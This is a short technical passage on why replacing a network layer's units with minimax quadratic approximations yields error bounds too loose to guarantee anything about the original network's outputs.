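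A converted network could support a guarantee about its original if the analyst knew the largest possible difference between their outputs. For the quadratics that are easiest to read, this difference is usually too large for a useful guarantee. Suppose an analyst replaces each ordinary unit in the trigger layer with the minimax quadratic for the range from −4 to 4. Each unit's error is at most 0.25, but the errors of all 100 units can total 25, which is more than four standard deviations of the layer's output. A higher-degree polynomial would tighten the bound, but the analyst would lose the interaction matrix that made the conversion worthwhile.
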